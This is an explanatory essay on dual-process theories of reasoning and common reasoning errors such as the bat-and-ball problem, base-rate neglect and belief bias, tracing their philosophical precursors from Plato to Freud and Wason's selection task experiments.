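# Dual-Process Accounts of the Mind and Human Reasoning Errors

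## What dual-process accounts claim, and the errors they try to explain

Dual-process accounts are theories in psychology and philosophy that divide human thinking into two kinds, one quick and nearly effortless, the other slow and laborious. An educated adult knows at once what half of $100 is (an example from De Neys's 2023 paper *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*). Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places (an example from Frederick's 2005 paper *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*) takes a method, patience and probably a sheet of paper. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used this distinction to explain why people often get a question wrong, and tend to make the same mistake, even when they understand the question and know everything they need to answer it.

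The two kinds of thinking are usually called System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced these names in 1999 as neutral labels for a dozen or so competing theories. System 1 is fast, intuitive and takes little effort. System 2 is slower, takes more effort and draws on working memory, which holds a few items in mind while a person uses them, such as a carried digit in long multiplication. Stanovich and Jonathan Evans, who helped found the field, have since returned to the terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) explains that the word "system" wrongly suggests that each kind of thinking happens in a single part of the brain. Many writers still use the two pairs of names interchangeably.

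### Three divisions

Writers on the subject often treat three different contrasts as one. The oldest, reason against passion, concerns whether a person is moved by a judgment about what is true or worth doing, or by anger, fear or appetite. Fast against slow concerns how long a process takes. Automatic against controlled concerns whether a person has to start the process and keep it going. For example, a literate adult who looks at a word in a familiar language reads it whether they want to or not, but doing long division takes deliberate effort.

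The features in these contrasts don't always occur together. A man who spends a month planning revenge thinks slowly and with full control, while furious. A shopper may misjudge a price at a glance without feeling any emotion. Someone hurrying through a tax form applies rules deliberately, but quickly and badly. Evans and Stanovich allow for this last case. They hold that deliberate reasoning can be slow and careful or quick and casual, and they consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from a fast answer.

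The link between feeling and fast thinking is looser than popular versions of the theory suggest. In *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, Evans (2008) collected 22 pairs of attributes that theorists had assigned to the two systems, including rapid and slow, automatic and controlled, unconscious and conscious, and associative and rule-based. Emotion is not on the list, though Evans remarks that it would clearly belong to System 1 and that some theorists had explicitly put it there. Five years later, Evans and Stanovich's table had basic emotions on one side and complex emotions on the other, in a part of the table that they chose not to discuss.

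Evans and Stanovich also shorten the list, keeping two defining features of Type 2 processing. It needs working memory, and it involves what they call cognitive decoupling, the ability to think through a supposed situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processing does not need working memory and runs on its own once triggered. They treat every other feature, including speed, as only a "typical correlate", which often goes along with one type but need not.

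### Errors and standards

An answer is wrong only relative to a standard. The standard is arithmetic for a sum, usually probability theory for a forecast, logic for an argument, and consistency for a series of choices. A bias is a systematic departure from that standard. If a hundred people misjudge a price and their answers scatter evenly above and below it, they have made mistakes but show no bias.

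Many biases come from heuristics, simple rules that replace a fuller calculation and often work. De Neys describes two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A player who draws a red marble wins a prize. Many people prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles, even though the chance of winning is 9 percent with the large tray and 10 percent with the small one. Counting the red marbles is a heuristic, and it would give the right answer if both trays held the same number of white marbles. The two-tray question is a conflict problem because the tempting answer differs from the answer the standard requires. In a no-conflict problem, the two answers agree. Psychologists use no-conflict problems as a control because a person can solve them with little or no reasoning.

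### Test problems

The most famous conflict problem concerns a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? For most people the number that comes to mind is 10 cents. Write x for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would have to cost $1.10 to be a dollar more, and the total would be $1.20. If the bat cost $1.00 instead, the total would be $1.10, but the bat would cost only 90 cents more than the ball.

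Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in a passage quoted in Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), suggest that people think of 10 cents because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the price of a ball. Frederick gives several reasons to think that the wrong number comes first even for people who end up with the right one. On the answer sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, guessing that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. People also do far better when the numbers less readily suggest a wrong answer, as in a problem where a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the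 bagel costs 12 cents), so the errors on the bat and ball problem are not simply due to people being unable to do the algebra.

Frederick made the bat and ball the first item of a three-question quiz, the Cognitive Reflection Test. Of 3,428 people who took it, most of them university students, 33 percent got every question wrong and 17 percent got every question right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the best results, fewer than half had a perfect score.

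Base-rate problems take probability theory as their standard. Suppose that a study includes 900 artists and 100 lawyers, and that a researcher picks one person at random and describes someone who sounds like a lawyer: argumentative, well dressed, careful with words. Is this person more likely to be a lawyer or an artist? The base rate is the share of each group before anyone reads a description. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine it with the description:

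odds after the description = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the description is to fit a lawyer than an artist. If it is 4, the odds that the person is a lawyer are (100/900) × 4 = 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. Counting people gives the same result. If the description fits 40 of the 100 lawyers and 90 of the 900 artists, then 40 of the 130 people it fits are lawyers. The description deserves some weight, since it raises the chance of a lawyer from 10 percent to 31 percent, but "artist" is still the better answer. "Lawyer" becomes the better answer only when the likelihood ratio is above 9.

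Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, ran the original experiment with engineers and lawyers. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions. One was of Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old man who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The likelihood ratio for Jack's description is the same in both groups, so the odds that he is an engineer should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times higher in the group with more engineers. If the group with fewer engineers puts the probability at 50 percent, the other group should put it at about 84 percent. The average estimates were 50 and 55 percent.

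When these people had no description, they used the base rates correctly, answering 30 and 70 percent. But Kahneman and Tversky wrote one of the five descriptions, of a man named Dick, to contain nothing about his profession, and the median answer for Dick was 50 percent in both groups. Even an uninformative description led people to ignore the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge by representativeness, or how closely a description matches their picture of an engineer or a lawyer.

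An answer that follows a stereotype against the base rates is not an error in itself, because a strong enough stereotype can outweigh them. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, had a language model rate how typical various adjectives are of various professions. They used the ratio of two ratings to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an adjective is in one profession than in another. Among 88 test items from earlier research, the strongest pairs "loud" with a high school coach rather than a librarian, at a ratio of about 8.8, and a typical item comes out near 2.6. These figures are rough, because typicality ratings are not real frequencies. If they are accurate, none of the 88 stereotypes would justify choosing the rarer profession in a group split 900 to 100, which would take a ratio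 above 9. In a group split 700 to 300 the threshold is only 2.3, so a typical stereotype would just about justify it.

People also differ a good deal in what they attend to. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, varied both the base rates and the strength of the stereotype across 240 questions. Of their 151 participants, 54 percent relied mainly on the stereotype, 17 percent relied mainly on the base rates, and 28 percent gave weight to both.

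Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the argument is deductively valid. An argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false. An example of an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is "Nothing addictive is inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes." The conclusion is true, since coffee is also addictive, but it does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes existed but were not addictive, both premises would be true and every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

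Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people arguments of this kind in three experiments. Evans and Stanovich report the combined results:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Is it believable? | Share who accepted the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | Yes | No | 56% |
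| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | No | Yes | 71% |
| Some millionaires are not rich people | No | No | 10% |

The arguments about cigarettes and millionaires have the same invalid logical form, but people accepted one seven times as often as the other. People also accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. Believability made a bigger difference for invalid arguments (61 percentage points) than for valid ones (33).

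Whether all of this counts as error depends on the standard. The task is to judge whether a conclusion necessarily follows, and by that standard 71 percent of the answers about cigarettes were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people's existing beliefs are often good evidence. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theorists who treat reasoning as a matter of probability from the start don't need to oppose logic and belief.

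Three more biases affect estimates and choices. In anchoring, a number that a person has just seen pulls a later estimate toward it. A buyer who has read an asking price of $500,000 will tend to value the same house more highly than one who has read $400,000. In framing, a change of wording alone changes a person's choice, as when patients accept an operation with a 90 percent survival rate but refuse it when the surgeon speaks of a 10 percent death rate. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of equal size, so that many people decline a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100. Choices that change with framing are plainly inconsistent, but it is less obvious what standard loss aversion breaks, since it might be just a preference.

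### The simple story of error

The simplest dual-process explanation of these errors is that people keep the first answer that comes to mind (10 cents, the lawyer, "yes, that follows") because checking it takes effort, and they avoid mental effort where they can. Beucler and De Neys (2026), in *When fast is right and slow is wrong (rethinking intuition and deliberation)*, sum up this view of people with the field's phrase "cognitive misers". Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made a version of this explanation famous. Theorists call an account default-interventionist if, as here, System 1 supplies a first answer and System 2 only sometimes revises it.

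For conflict problems, the dual-process explanation also depends on the assumption that only deliberation can produce the correct answer, which De Neys calls exclusivity. Without this assumption, 5 cents might come to mind as quickly as 10, and an error would no longer show that the person had failed to deliberate.

Given that premise, the account makes testable predictions. People who solve a conflict problem should take longer than people who give the tempting answer. A tight deadline should produce more errors. Mental load from a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, should do the same, because it uses up the working memory needed for a correction. The account also predicts the kind of error people will make. Evans and Stanovich point out that if a deadline merely made the task harder, people would start to guess and their answers would become random. On the dual-process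 account, people should instead give the tempting answer more often, with belief bias growing as logical accuracy falls.

Dual-process accounts also imply that people with more cognitive ability, and more inclination to use it, will do better on conflict problems. On no-conflict problems their advantage should be small, since the quick answer is already right. If people make errors mostly because they are reluctant to make an effort, telling them to think carefully or paying them for correct answers should also help.

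The prediction that fear, anger or stress should push people toward their intuitive answers has a weaker basis. It depends on assigning emotion to System 1, which Evans did in passing and which the later table complicates. It is also unclear how emotion would affect answers to a problem about the price of a ball, since a frightened person might accept the first answer or check it twice.

Leading dual-process theorists reject the idea that System 1 produces errors and System 2 produces correct answers. Evans and Stanovich call this perhaps the most persistent fallacy about their theories, and they complain that some colleagues imply it by calling slow thinking "rational". Beucler and De Neys find the same assumption in *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book on public policy, which describes the second kind of thinking as "reflective and rational". Quick thinking can also be correct,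 as when people know without deliberating that 2 + 2 is 4. Evans and Stanovich think its accuracy depends on the environment. It works well when practice has taught a person which cues to trust, but badly when no familiar cue is useful or when someone else has arranged the cues for profit, as the designers of supermarket floors do.

Slow thinking can also lead to errors. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* discusses one of them, the indiscriminate use of statistical reasoning. Someone who has learned about base-rate neglect might work carefully through the case of the 900 artists and 100 lawyers and answer "artist" because there are more artists. But if the description were 20 times as likely to fit a lawyer as an artist, the chance of a lawyer would be 69 percent, and someone who quickly relied on the stereotype would have given the more likely answer.

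## Reason and passion in philosophical texts, from Plato to William James and Freud

Philosophers divided the mind into parts long before psychologists measured response times. Their main evidence was inner conflict, in which a person wants to do something while also resisting it. This evidence is mostly about action. A dieter who eats a slice of cake may have no false beliefs about cake, whereas someone who thinks the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem does have a false belief. So even a good argument from temptation doesn't automatically explain mistakes about prices or base rates.

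### Plato's chariot

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC, Socrates compares the soul to a charioteer driving two winged horses. The charioteer stands for the mind, and he wants to drive to the top of heaven and see justice, knowledge and beauty as they really are. The gods have only good horses, but a human charioteer has one good horse and one bad one. The good horse loves honor and modesty and obeys spoken commands. The bad horse wants sex, is deaf, and hardly obeys the whip.

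Socrates describes what happens when a man meets a beautiful youth. The bad horse bolts toward him. The good horse and the charioteer resist, but the bad horse keeps troubling them until they go along with it. Up close, the youth's face reminds the charioteer of true beauty. He falls backward in awe, pulling the reins so hard that both horses land on their haunches. As soon as the bad horse has its breath back, it calls the other two cowards and accuses them of breaking an agreement. They beg for a delay. When the agreed time comes, they pretend to have forgotten, but the bad horse reminds them and the struggle begins again. After many rounds, the sight of the youth terrifies the bad horse, and it obeys the charioteer.

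Plato's chariot allegory fits poorly with the idea of careful thought restraining blind impulse. The charioteer calculates nothing, and he stops the chariot because of a sudden memory and a jolt of fear. The bad horse argues, bargains and remembers appointments, and it learns to behave through pain rather than persuasion. Plato also sees good in passion. Socrates calls love the best kind of inspired madness because it makes the soul's wings grow, and he blames some broken wings on incompetent drivers.

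### The argument from opposites

Plato's *Republic*, probably written a few years before the chariot passage, argues that the soul has parts, which the chariot only illustrates. In Book IV, Socrates starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and toward the same object. He then explains some apparent exceptions. A man who stands still while waving his hands has one part at rest and another in motion. A top spinning on one spot is at rest with respect to its upright axis and in motion with respect to its circumference. An archer seems to push the bow away and pull it closer at once, but one hand pushes and the other pulls.

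The argument then runs as follows:

1. Nothing can do or undergo opposites at once, in the same respect and toward the same object.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites.
3. People are sometimes thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
4. So the soul contains one thing that urges them to drink and a different thing that holds them back.

Socrates doesn't explain why a thirsty person would refuse to drink. Eric Brown, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, suggests the example of a patient about to have surgery. Socrates says that the refusal comes from reasoning and the urge to drink from feelings and diseases, and he calls these two parts of the soul the rational and the appetitive.

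He also insists that thirst is a desire for drink, not for good drink. The argument needs this point because if thirst were a desire for good drink, a patient who learned that the water was harmful would stop wanting it, and there would be no conflict to explain.

### Leontius and the third part

The next question is where anger belongs. Glaucon, who is talking with Socrates, guesses that it is part of appetite. Socrates replies with a story about Leontius, who was walking up to Athens from its port when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look, but the wish disgusted him. He covered his face and resisted for a while, then ran up to the bodies with his eyes wide open and told his eyes to take their fill of the fine spectacle.

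Plato uses the story to separate anger from appetite, since Leontius is angry at his own desire. He argues that anger can't belong to reason either, because children are full of rage from birth, but most acquire reason late and some never do. Animals also get angry without reasoning. Socrates then cites a line from Homer in which Odysseus strikes his chest and scolds his own heart. As Singpurwalla explains in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato’s Republic* (2010), Odysseus has come home to find his maids flirting with his enemies. He wants to punish them at once but judges that he should wait.

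Plato therefore adds a third part of the soul, which translators call spirit. It is the source of anger, shame and pride, and it seeks honor and victory. In a well-brought-up person, spirit sides with reason against appetite, and reason can call it back as a shepherd calls back a dog. Reason should rule because it is wise and plans for the whole soul. "Reason against passion" is a poor summary of Plato, because Leontius's anger is a passion that sides with reason.

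Socrates also has a motive for finding exactly three parts. He has described an ideal city with three classes (rulers, soldiers and people who make money), and he is looking for the same arrangement in the individual. His argument could still be right, but his motive is a reason to check whether the examples really show three parts.

### Does conflict prove separate parts?

The second step of the argument is open to doubt. A person can want to drink and also want *not* to drink without contradiction, because these are two opposed desires, not the presence and absence of the same desire. One thing can be under two opposed forces, like the rope in a tug-of-war. Plato could reply that a rope moves only one way at a time and that different teams pull it, as different hands hold the archer's bow. But the teams are the sources of the forces, not parts of the rope, and a single person could likewise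 have two sources of desire, such as a dry throat and a doctor's warning.

The principle also allows opposites in different respects. The patient might want the water because it is cold and refuse it because it is dangerous. A difference in respect may not require a difference in parts, since the axis and circumference of a top are two aspects of one solid object. Brown reports that some scholars take Plato's parts to be merely conceptual, like subsets of a set, but Brown thinks the text describes each part as rather like an independent agent.

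If every conflict requires a new part of the soul, there may be no limit to the number of parts. Someone with a hangover may crave a glass of wine and feel sick at the smell of it. Both reactions are bodily and concern the same glass, so by Plato's principle appetite itself would have to split. The textbook *Plato's Republic* proposes that a conflict divides the soul only when a person rejects a desire for a reason, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but refuses it because he is trying to quit. A clash between two desires, as in the hangover case, shows only that a person has many desires. But Leontius's disgust doesn't seem to be a reasoned refusal, so this rule also removes the main argument for spirit as a separate part.

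Singpurwalla describes a related problem for the view that each part is like a small person. If a part has its own desires, goal and calculations about how to reach that goal, it could conflict with itself, and explaining that conflict would require further parts. The view also makes it hard to say which of the three agents is the self, or why the whole person should be responsible for what one of them does. Plato doesn't insist on three parts. Socrates says that a just man brings the three into harmony, along with any others there may be between them.

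Brown points out that the argument from conflict can show that the mind is divided somewhere, but not what its parts are like. Plato relies on differences between people to describe the parts, since some people love wisdom, some honor and some money. These differences are real, but they could equally be differences in what people value, within a mind that has no separate parts.

### Aristotle on acting against better judgment

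In several of Plato's dialogues, Socrates denies that anyone willingly does what they believe to be worse. Philosophers call such behavior *akrasia*, or weakness of will (older translations have "incontinence"). In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts, and he tries to explain how someone can know that an action is worse and do it anyway.

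Aristotle answers that people can know something in more than one sense. They can have knowledge without using it, or know a general rule without applying it to the case in front of them, as when someone knows that dry food is good for people but doesn't register that this food is dry. Strong feelings make such lapses more likely. Anger and sexual desire change the body, and Aristotle compares people overcome by them to people who are asleep, mad or drunk. Saying the right words doesn't show that they are using what they know, since a drunk person can also recite the philosopher Empedocles.

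Aristotle gives the example of a man who has a rule against tasting something. The man also believes that everything sweet is pleasant, and he sees that this thing is sweet. If he has an appetite for it, he connects what he sees with his belief about pleasure instead of with the rule, and he eats. He still holds the rule, but in a sense he has reasoned his way to eating from two beliefs that may both be true.

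Scholars disagree about how close this comes to Socrates's view. On one reading, the weak person fully knows what to do but feeling is stronger, and Aristotle withholds the word "knowledge" only because the person fails to act on it. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, finds this hard to defend because Aristotle says that the ignorance later dissolves and the person regains the knowledge. That makes sense if the person had lost a clear grasp of what they should do, but not if they had only failed to act.

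Aristotle also distinguishes impetuous people, who follow their feelings without deliberating, from weak people, who deliberate and reach a conclusion but don't stick to it. The simple dual-process account of the bat-and-ball problem treats the error as something like impetuosity, a failure to stop and think. It is less useful for explaining why someone works out the right answer and still does the wrong thing.

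Aristotle's description of anger is closer to a modern account of hasty judgment than anything in Plato's chariot allegory. He says that anger listens to reason but mishears it, like a servant who runs off before hearing the whole order, or a dog that barks at a knock before finding out whether the visitor is a friend. Someone learns of an insult, concludes that such things call for a fight, and immediately becomes angry. Aristotle thinks giving in to anger is less shameful than giving in to appetite because anger involves a kind of reasoning.

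Aristotle doesn't think that deliberate choices are always better. The self-indulgent man pursues excessive pleasures because he thinks he should, and Aristotle considers him harder to cure than the weak man, who regrets what he did. A feeling can also lead someone to give up a bad resolution. In a play by Sophocles, Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to tell a lie, but Neoptolemus finds lying so painful that he abandons the plan, and Aristotle says that he deserves praise.

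### The Stoics and the single mind

Plato's argument assumes that people want and refuse the same thing at the same time. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, denied this. Hendrik Lorenz explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* that they thought the adult mind had no parts and was rational throughout. A person has an impression, for example that something in view would be nice to eat, and then either assents to it or doesn't. An adult has no impulse to act without assenting to an impression.

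For Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, it followed that a passion is a mistaken judgment. Someone who grieves over lost money judges that something bad has happened and that distress is appropriate. The Stoics held that only vice is truly bad for a person, so the grief rests on an error about what matters. To explain why people can't simply stop being angry, Chrysippus compared them to runners. A walker can stop at will, but a runner's momentum carries him further than he wants to go. Chrysippus could therefore explain the loss of control without a second part of the soul that opposes reason.

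According to the ancient writer Plutarch, the Stoics said that reason is a single faculty that turns first one way and then the other, too quickly for anyone to notice. On this view, Leontius decides to look, then decides not to, then decides to look again. He never has opposed attitudes at the same time, so Plato's principle doesn't apply. The reply is clever but almost impossible to test by introspection. A change too fast to notice would feel just like two simultaneous pulls, so nothing Leontius could report would support either side.

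The Stoics have more difficulty explaining a visitor to a glass-floored tower, who may stay afraid while remaining convinced that the floor is safe. A Stoic who calls this oscillation has to say that the visitor keeps losing and regaining that conviction. The idea that nothing moves an adult without reason's assent was difficult to defend, and Lorenz reports that Posidonius, a prominent Stoic of the first century BC, apparently gave it up. The evidence is hard to interpret, but Posidonius seems to have accepted that adults have motivating forces that don't depend on assent and that reason can't fully control.

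Epicurus, the founder of a rival school, also traced error to the rational part of the soul. He held that all sense impressions are true and that mistakes arise only when the rational part interprets them. In the simple account of the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, the mistake comes first and reasoning may correct it.

### Hume's reversal

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), rejected the idea that reason should rule, writing that it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He used "reason" to mean working out how ideas are related, as in mathematics, and finding out what causes what. Neither, he argued, can move anyone to act without a desire. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what he owes, and the arithmetic alone does not make him care about the total.

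Hume also argued that a passion can't conflict with reason, because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. A belief does, which is why it can be false. Anger, for Hume, no more represents something than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. People may call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone fears a danger that doesn't exist, or when it leads them to choose means that won't work. In both cases, strictly speaking, the belief is unreasonable, not the passion.

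Hume still has to explain the thirsty patient. He distinguishes violent passions from calm ones, such as the love of life or kindness to children, which cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. In his view, the patient's wish to survive the operation is a calm passion that outweighs his thirst, a violent one. People call it strength of mind when someone's calm passions habitually prevail over the violent ones.

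This dispute is partly about words. For Plato, reason has desires of its own, including a love of truth and a wish for what is good for the whole soul, so he could agree with Hume that a calm desire holds the patient back, and call that desire rational. But they also disagree about whether reason can discover what is worth wanting, as Plato thinks, or only facts and means, as Hume thinks. The experience of conflict doesn't settle this, because a calm desire for health would feel the same on either view.

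Hume discusses quick thinking separately from the passions. In his example, a traveler who comes to a river stops at once, without recalling any cases of drowning, because past experience has made the inference from water to drowning a habit. This thinking is fast and automatic, but it is a belief about cause and effect, so in Hume's system it belongs with the understanding.

### James and Freud

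In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James drew a distinction much closer to the modern one, between reasoning and trains of thought in which one image suggests the next. He told of a man who found his boat full of dirt and water, made wiping gestures to his terrier and asked for the sponge. The dog ran to the house and fetched it, though it had not been trained to do so. James thought this required only ordinary association.

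A reasoner breaks a situation down, picks out one feature and works out what follows from it. Suppose a shopper rejects a piece of cloth because it looks as if it would fade. The shopper may be right, but James would call the judgment merely empirical. A shopper who knows that the color contains an unstable dye, and concludes that the cloth will fade, has reasoned. Reasoning works in situations the thinker has never met, whereas association is unreliable without past experience. Evans and Stanovich similarly tie the accuracy of quick thinking to familiar cues. Reasoning fails when a person picks the wrong feature or is mistaken about what follows from it.

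James's division is not about emotion, or really about speed. He had a lamp whose flame flickered unless he raised the collar around the chimney by about a sixteenth of an inch, which he discovered by accident after much annoyance. He wrote that someone who understood how air moves could have inferred the remedy immediately, so in this case reasoning would have been the faster method.

Sigmund Freud, like Plato, compared passion to a horse. In *The Ego and the Id* (1923), the id contains the passions, and the ego stands for reason and common sense. The ego is like a rider trying to control a stronger animal, who must often guide the horse where it already wants to go in order to stay on. In the same way, the ego carries out the id's wishes as if they were its own and gives respectable reasons for them. Jonathan Haidt later made a similar point about moral judgment with a rider on an elephant.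 Freud also described a third part, the superego, which watches and criticizes the ego. It takes the side of conscience, a little like Plato's spirit, but it can be so harsh that it makes people ill.

Freud drew his evidence from patients, who resisted certain memories during treatment without knowing it. He attributed the resistance to the ego and concluded that part of the ego must be unconscious. He also noted that people sometimes wake up with the answer to a mathematical problem they could not solve the day before. So on his account, the division between ego and id differs from the division between conscious and unconscious, and difficult intellectual work can happen without awareness. These observations support the theory less strongly than he supposed, because he himself interpreted the patients' behavior that was meant to confirm his theory.

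### What each theory divides

| | What is divided | What should rule | Where error comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Reason, spirit and appetite | Reason, with spirit as its ally | A lower part takes control, or reason lacks knowledge |
| Aristotle | Reasoned judgment and non-rational desire | Reason, in harmony with trained feelings | Feeling keeps people from using what they know, or they choose bad goals |
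| Chrysippus | Nothing, since the adult mind has no parts | Reason, which has no rival | Assent to a false impression |
| Hume | Reason and the passions | The passions | False beliefs about facts or means |
| James | Association and reasoning | Neither, though new situations call for reasoning | Unfamiliar situations, or picking out the wrong feature |
| Freud | Id, ego and superego | The ego, as far as it can | Wishes that the ego disguises as reasons |

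Only James divides kinds of thinking in anything like the modern way. Popular histories that trace Kahneman's two systems back to Plato's chariot leave out much of what Plato says. As Brown notes, Socrates gives beliefs, emotions and desires to every part of the soul, so there is no purely emotional part to match with System 1. Appetite also isn't always quick. Singpurwalla points to passages in which people ruled by appetite love money for its own sake, or take up politics and even a poor sort of philosophy because it happens to attract them. By Plato's standards, appetite rules a miser who spends every evening over his accounts, even though he is thinking slowly and with effort. Reason can also act quickly, as when the charioteer, who stands for the mind, stops in an instant.

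Plato's closest match to dual-process theory is in Book X of the *Republic*. A straight stick looks bent in water even after someone has measured it. Socrates again uses the principle of opposites to conclude that one part of the soul trusts measurement while an inferior part believes appearances. Singpurwalla suggests that the parts are different sources of judgment, one based on reasoning and the other on how things appear, and compares this view with dual-process theory. This view fits the bat and ball problem quite well, since 10 cents looks right but algebra gives 5 cents.

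But a person who sees a stick that looks bent in water, and would bet that it is straight, may have only one belief and a misleading experience. In that case, no opposed beliefs divide the soul. Socrates also does not say how long either kind of judgment takes, and someone who has pulled enough sticks out of the water can know at a glance that this one is straight.

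## The modern theory, from Wason and Evans to Kahneman

Philosophers who divided the mind into parts mostly relied on cases their readers would recognize, like the thirsty patient who refuses to drink. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, instead gave people small logical puzzles and wrote down what they said about their answers. In *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, his former students Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003) trace the first dual-process account of reasoning to these experiments.

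In a 1960 puzzle, Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Many people settled on something narrower, such as equal steps, and kept proposing sets that fit their guess. One person learned that "the difference between two numbers next to each other is the same" was wrong, then suggested adding the same number each time, which is the same rule in different words. Wason was fascinated by such replies, which sounded like reasoning but left the original guess unchanged.

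### Wason and Evans on the selection task

Wason's best-known puzzle uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. In one version, the visible sides show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is an A on one side, then there is a 3 on the other." Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards.

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The A card could have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 card could have an A, so the answer is A and 7. The 3 card can't break the rule, because an A on its other side would fit and the rule doesn't apply to other letters.

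Few people get this right. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem*, counted the choices of 128 people in four earlier experiments with rules of this form. In terms of the cards above, 59 chose A and 3, 42 chose A alone, and only 5 chose A and 7.

Wason first thought that people were trying to confirm the rule by finding an A paired with a 3, and people explained their choices the same way. Evans then added one word to the rule: "If there is an A on one side, then there is *not* a 3 on the other." Now only an A paired with a 3 breaks the rule, so A and 3 are the right cards to turn over. Evans recounts in *Deductive Reasoning* that most people still chose the two cards named in the rule. He called this tendency matching bias. It produces an error when the rule has no "not" in its second half and the correct answer when it has one. Stahl, Klauer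 and Erdfelder (2008) note that psychologists have replicated it several times, including with rules that have a "not" in the first half.

In 1975, Wason and Evans gave people affirmative and negative rules and asked them to justify each choice. According to Lucas's (2007) thesis on the selection task, people chose the same cards for both rules but gave different reasons. They talked about proving the affirmative rule true and the negative rule false.

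Most people picked the cards the rule mentioned, whether the rule was affirmative or negative. If the reasons they gave had caused these choices, anyone who turned over the 3 to disprove the negative rule must have understood how to disprove a rule, and should have turned over the 7 to disprove the affirmative one. Most people didn't. Wason and Evans concluded that an unconscious matching process had made the choice and that people had consciously justified it afterward. Wason called the quick, error-prone process "type 1" and the slower, deliberate one "type 2".

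Wason had seen people defend wrong answers in earlier experiments too. Some accepted that a card satisfied the rule but denied that it was relevant, and others insisted that a card was "irreversible". He and Evans described "distinct thought processes which fail to interact, so that conflict may remain unresolved". In a follow-up, they gave separate groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked people to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whatever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons.

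The mismatch is good evidence that people's explanations are unreliable. It is weaker evidence for two kinds of thinking, because a mind with only one kind could also have poor insight into how it works. Evans later tried to observe the process more directly by asking people to point a computer mouse at whichever card they were considering. They sometimes spent up to 13 seconds longer on the cards they chose, which Evans took as a sign that they were justifying a choice already made. But Maxwell Roberts suspected that people simply paused before clicking. When he showed the cards one at a time and required a yes or no for each, the difference disappeared. When he asked people to mark the cards they didn't want, they spent longer on those.

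It is also debatable whether choosing the 3 is a mistake. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in the 1990s that people treat the task as a search for useful information about a general rule. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom causes a rare rash learns more by asking people with the rash what they ate than by asking people without it. Likewise, if As and 3s are both rare, turning over a 3 can be more informative than turning over a 7. The task concerns only four cards, but people may apply a habit that works in other situations.

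Lucas describes a result that is awkward for this account. Matching bias goes away when the cards themselves say "not A" or "not 3", so that every card mentions something in the rule. Evans already had an explanation, which was that the word "not" usually directs attention to what it denies. "I did not go shopping", for example, is still about shopping. But people in these experiments didn't choose the logically correct cards any more often, so removing the bias was not enough to make them reason well.

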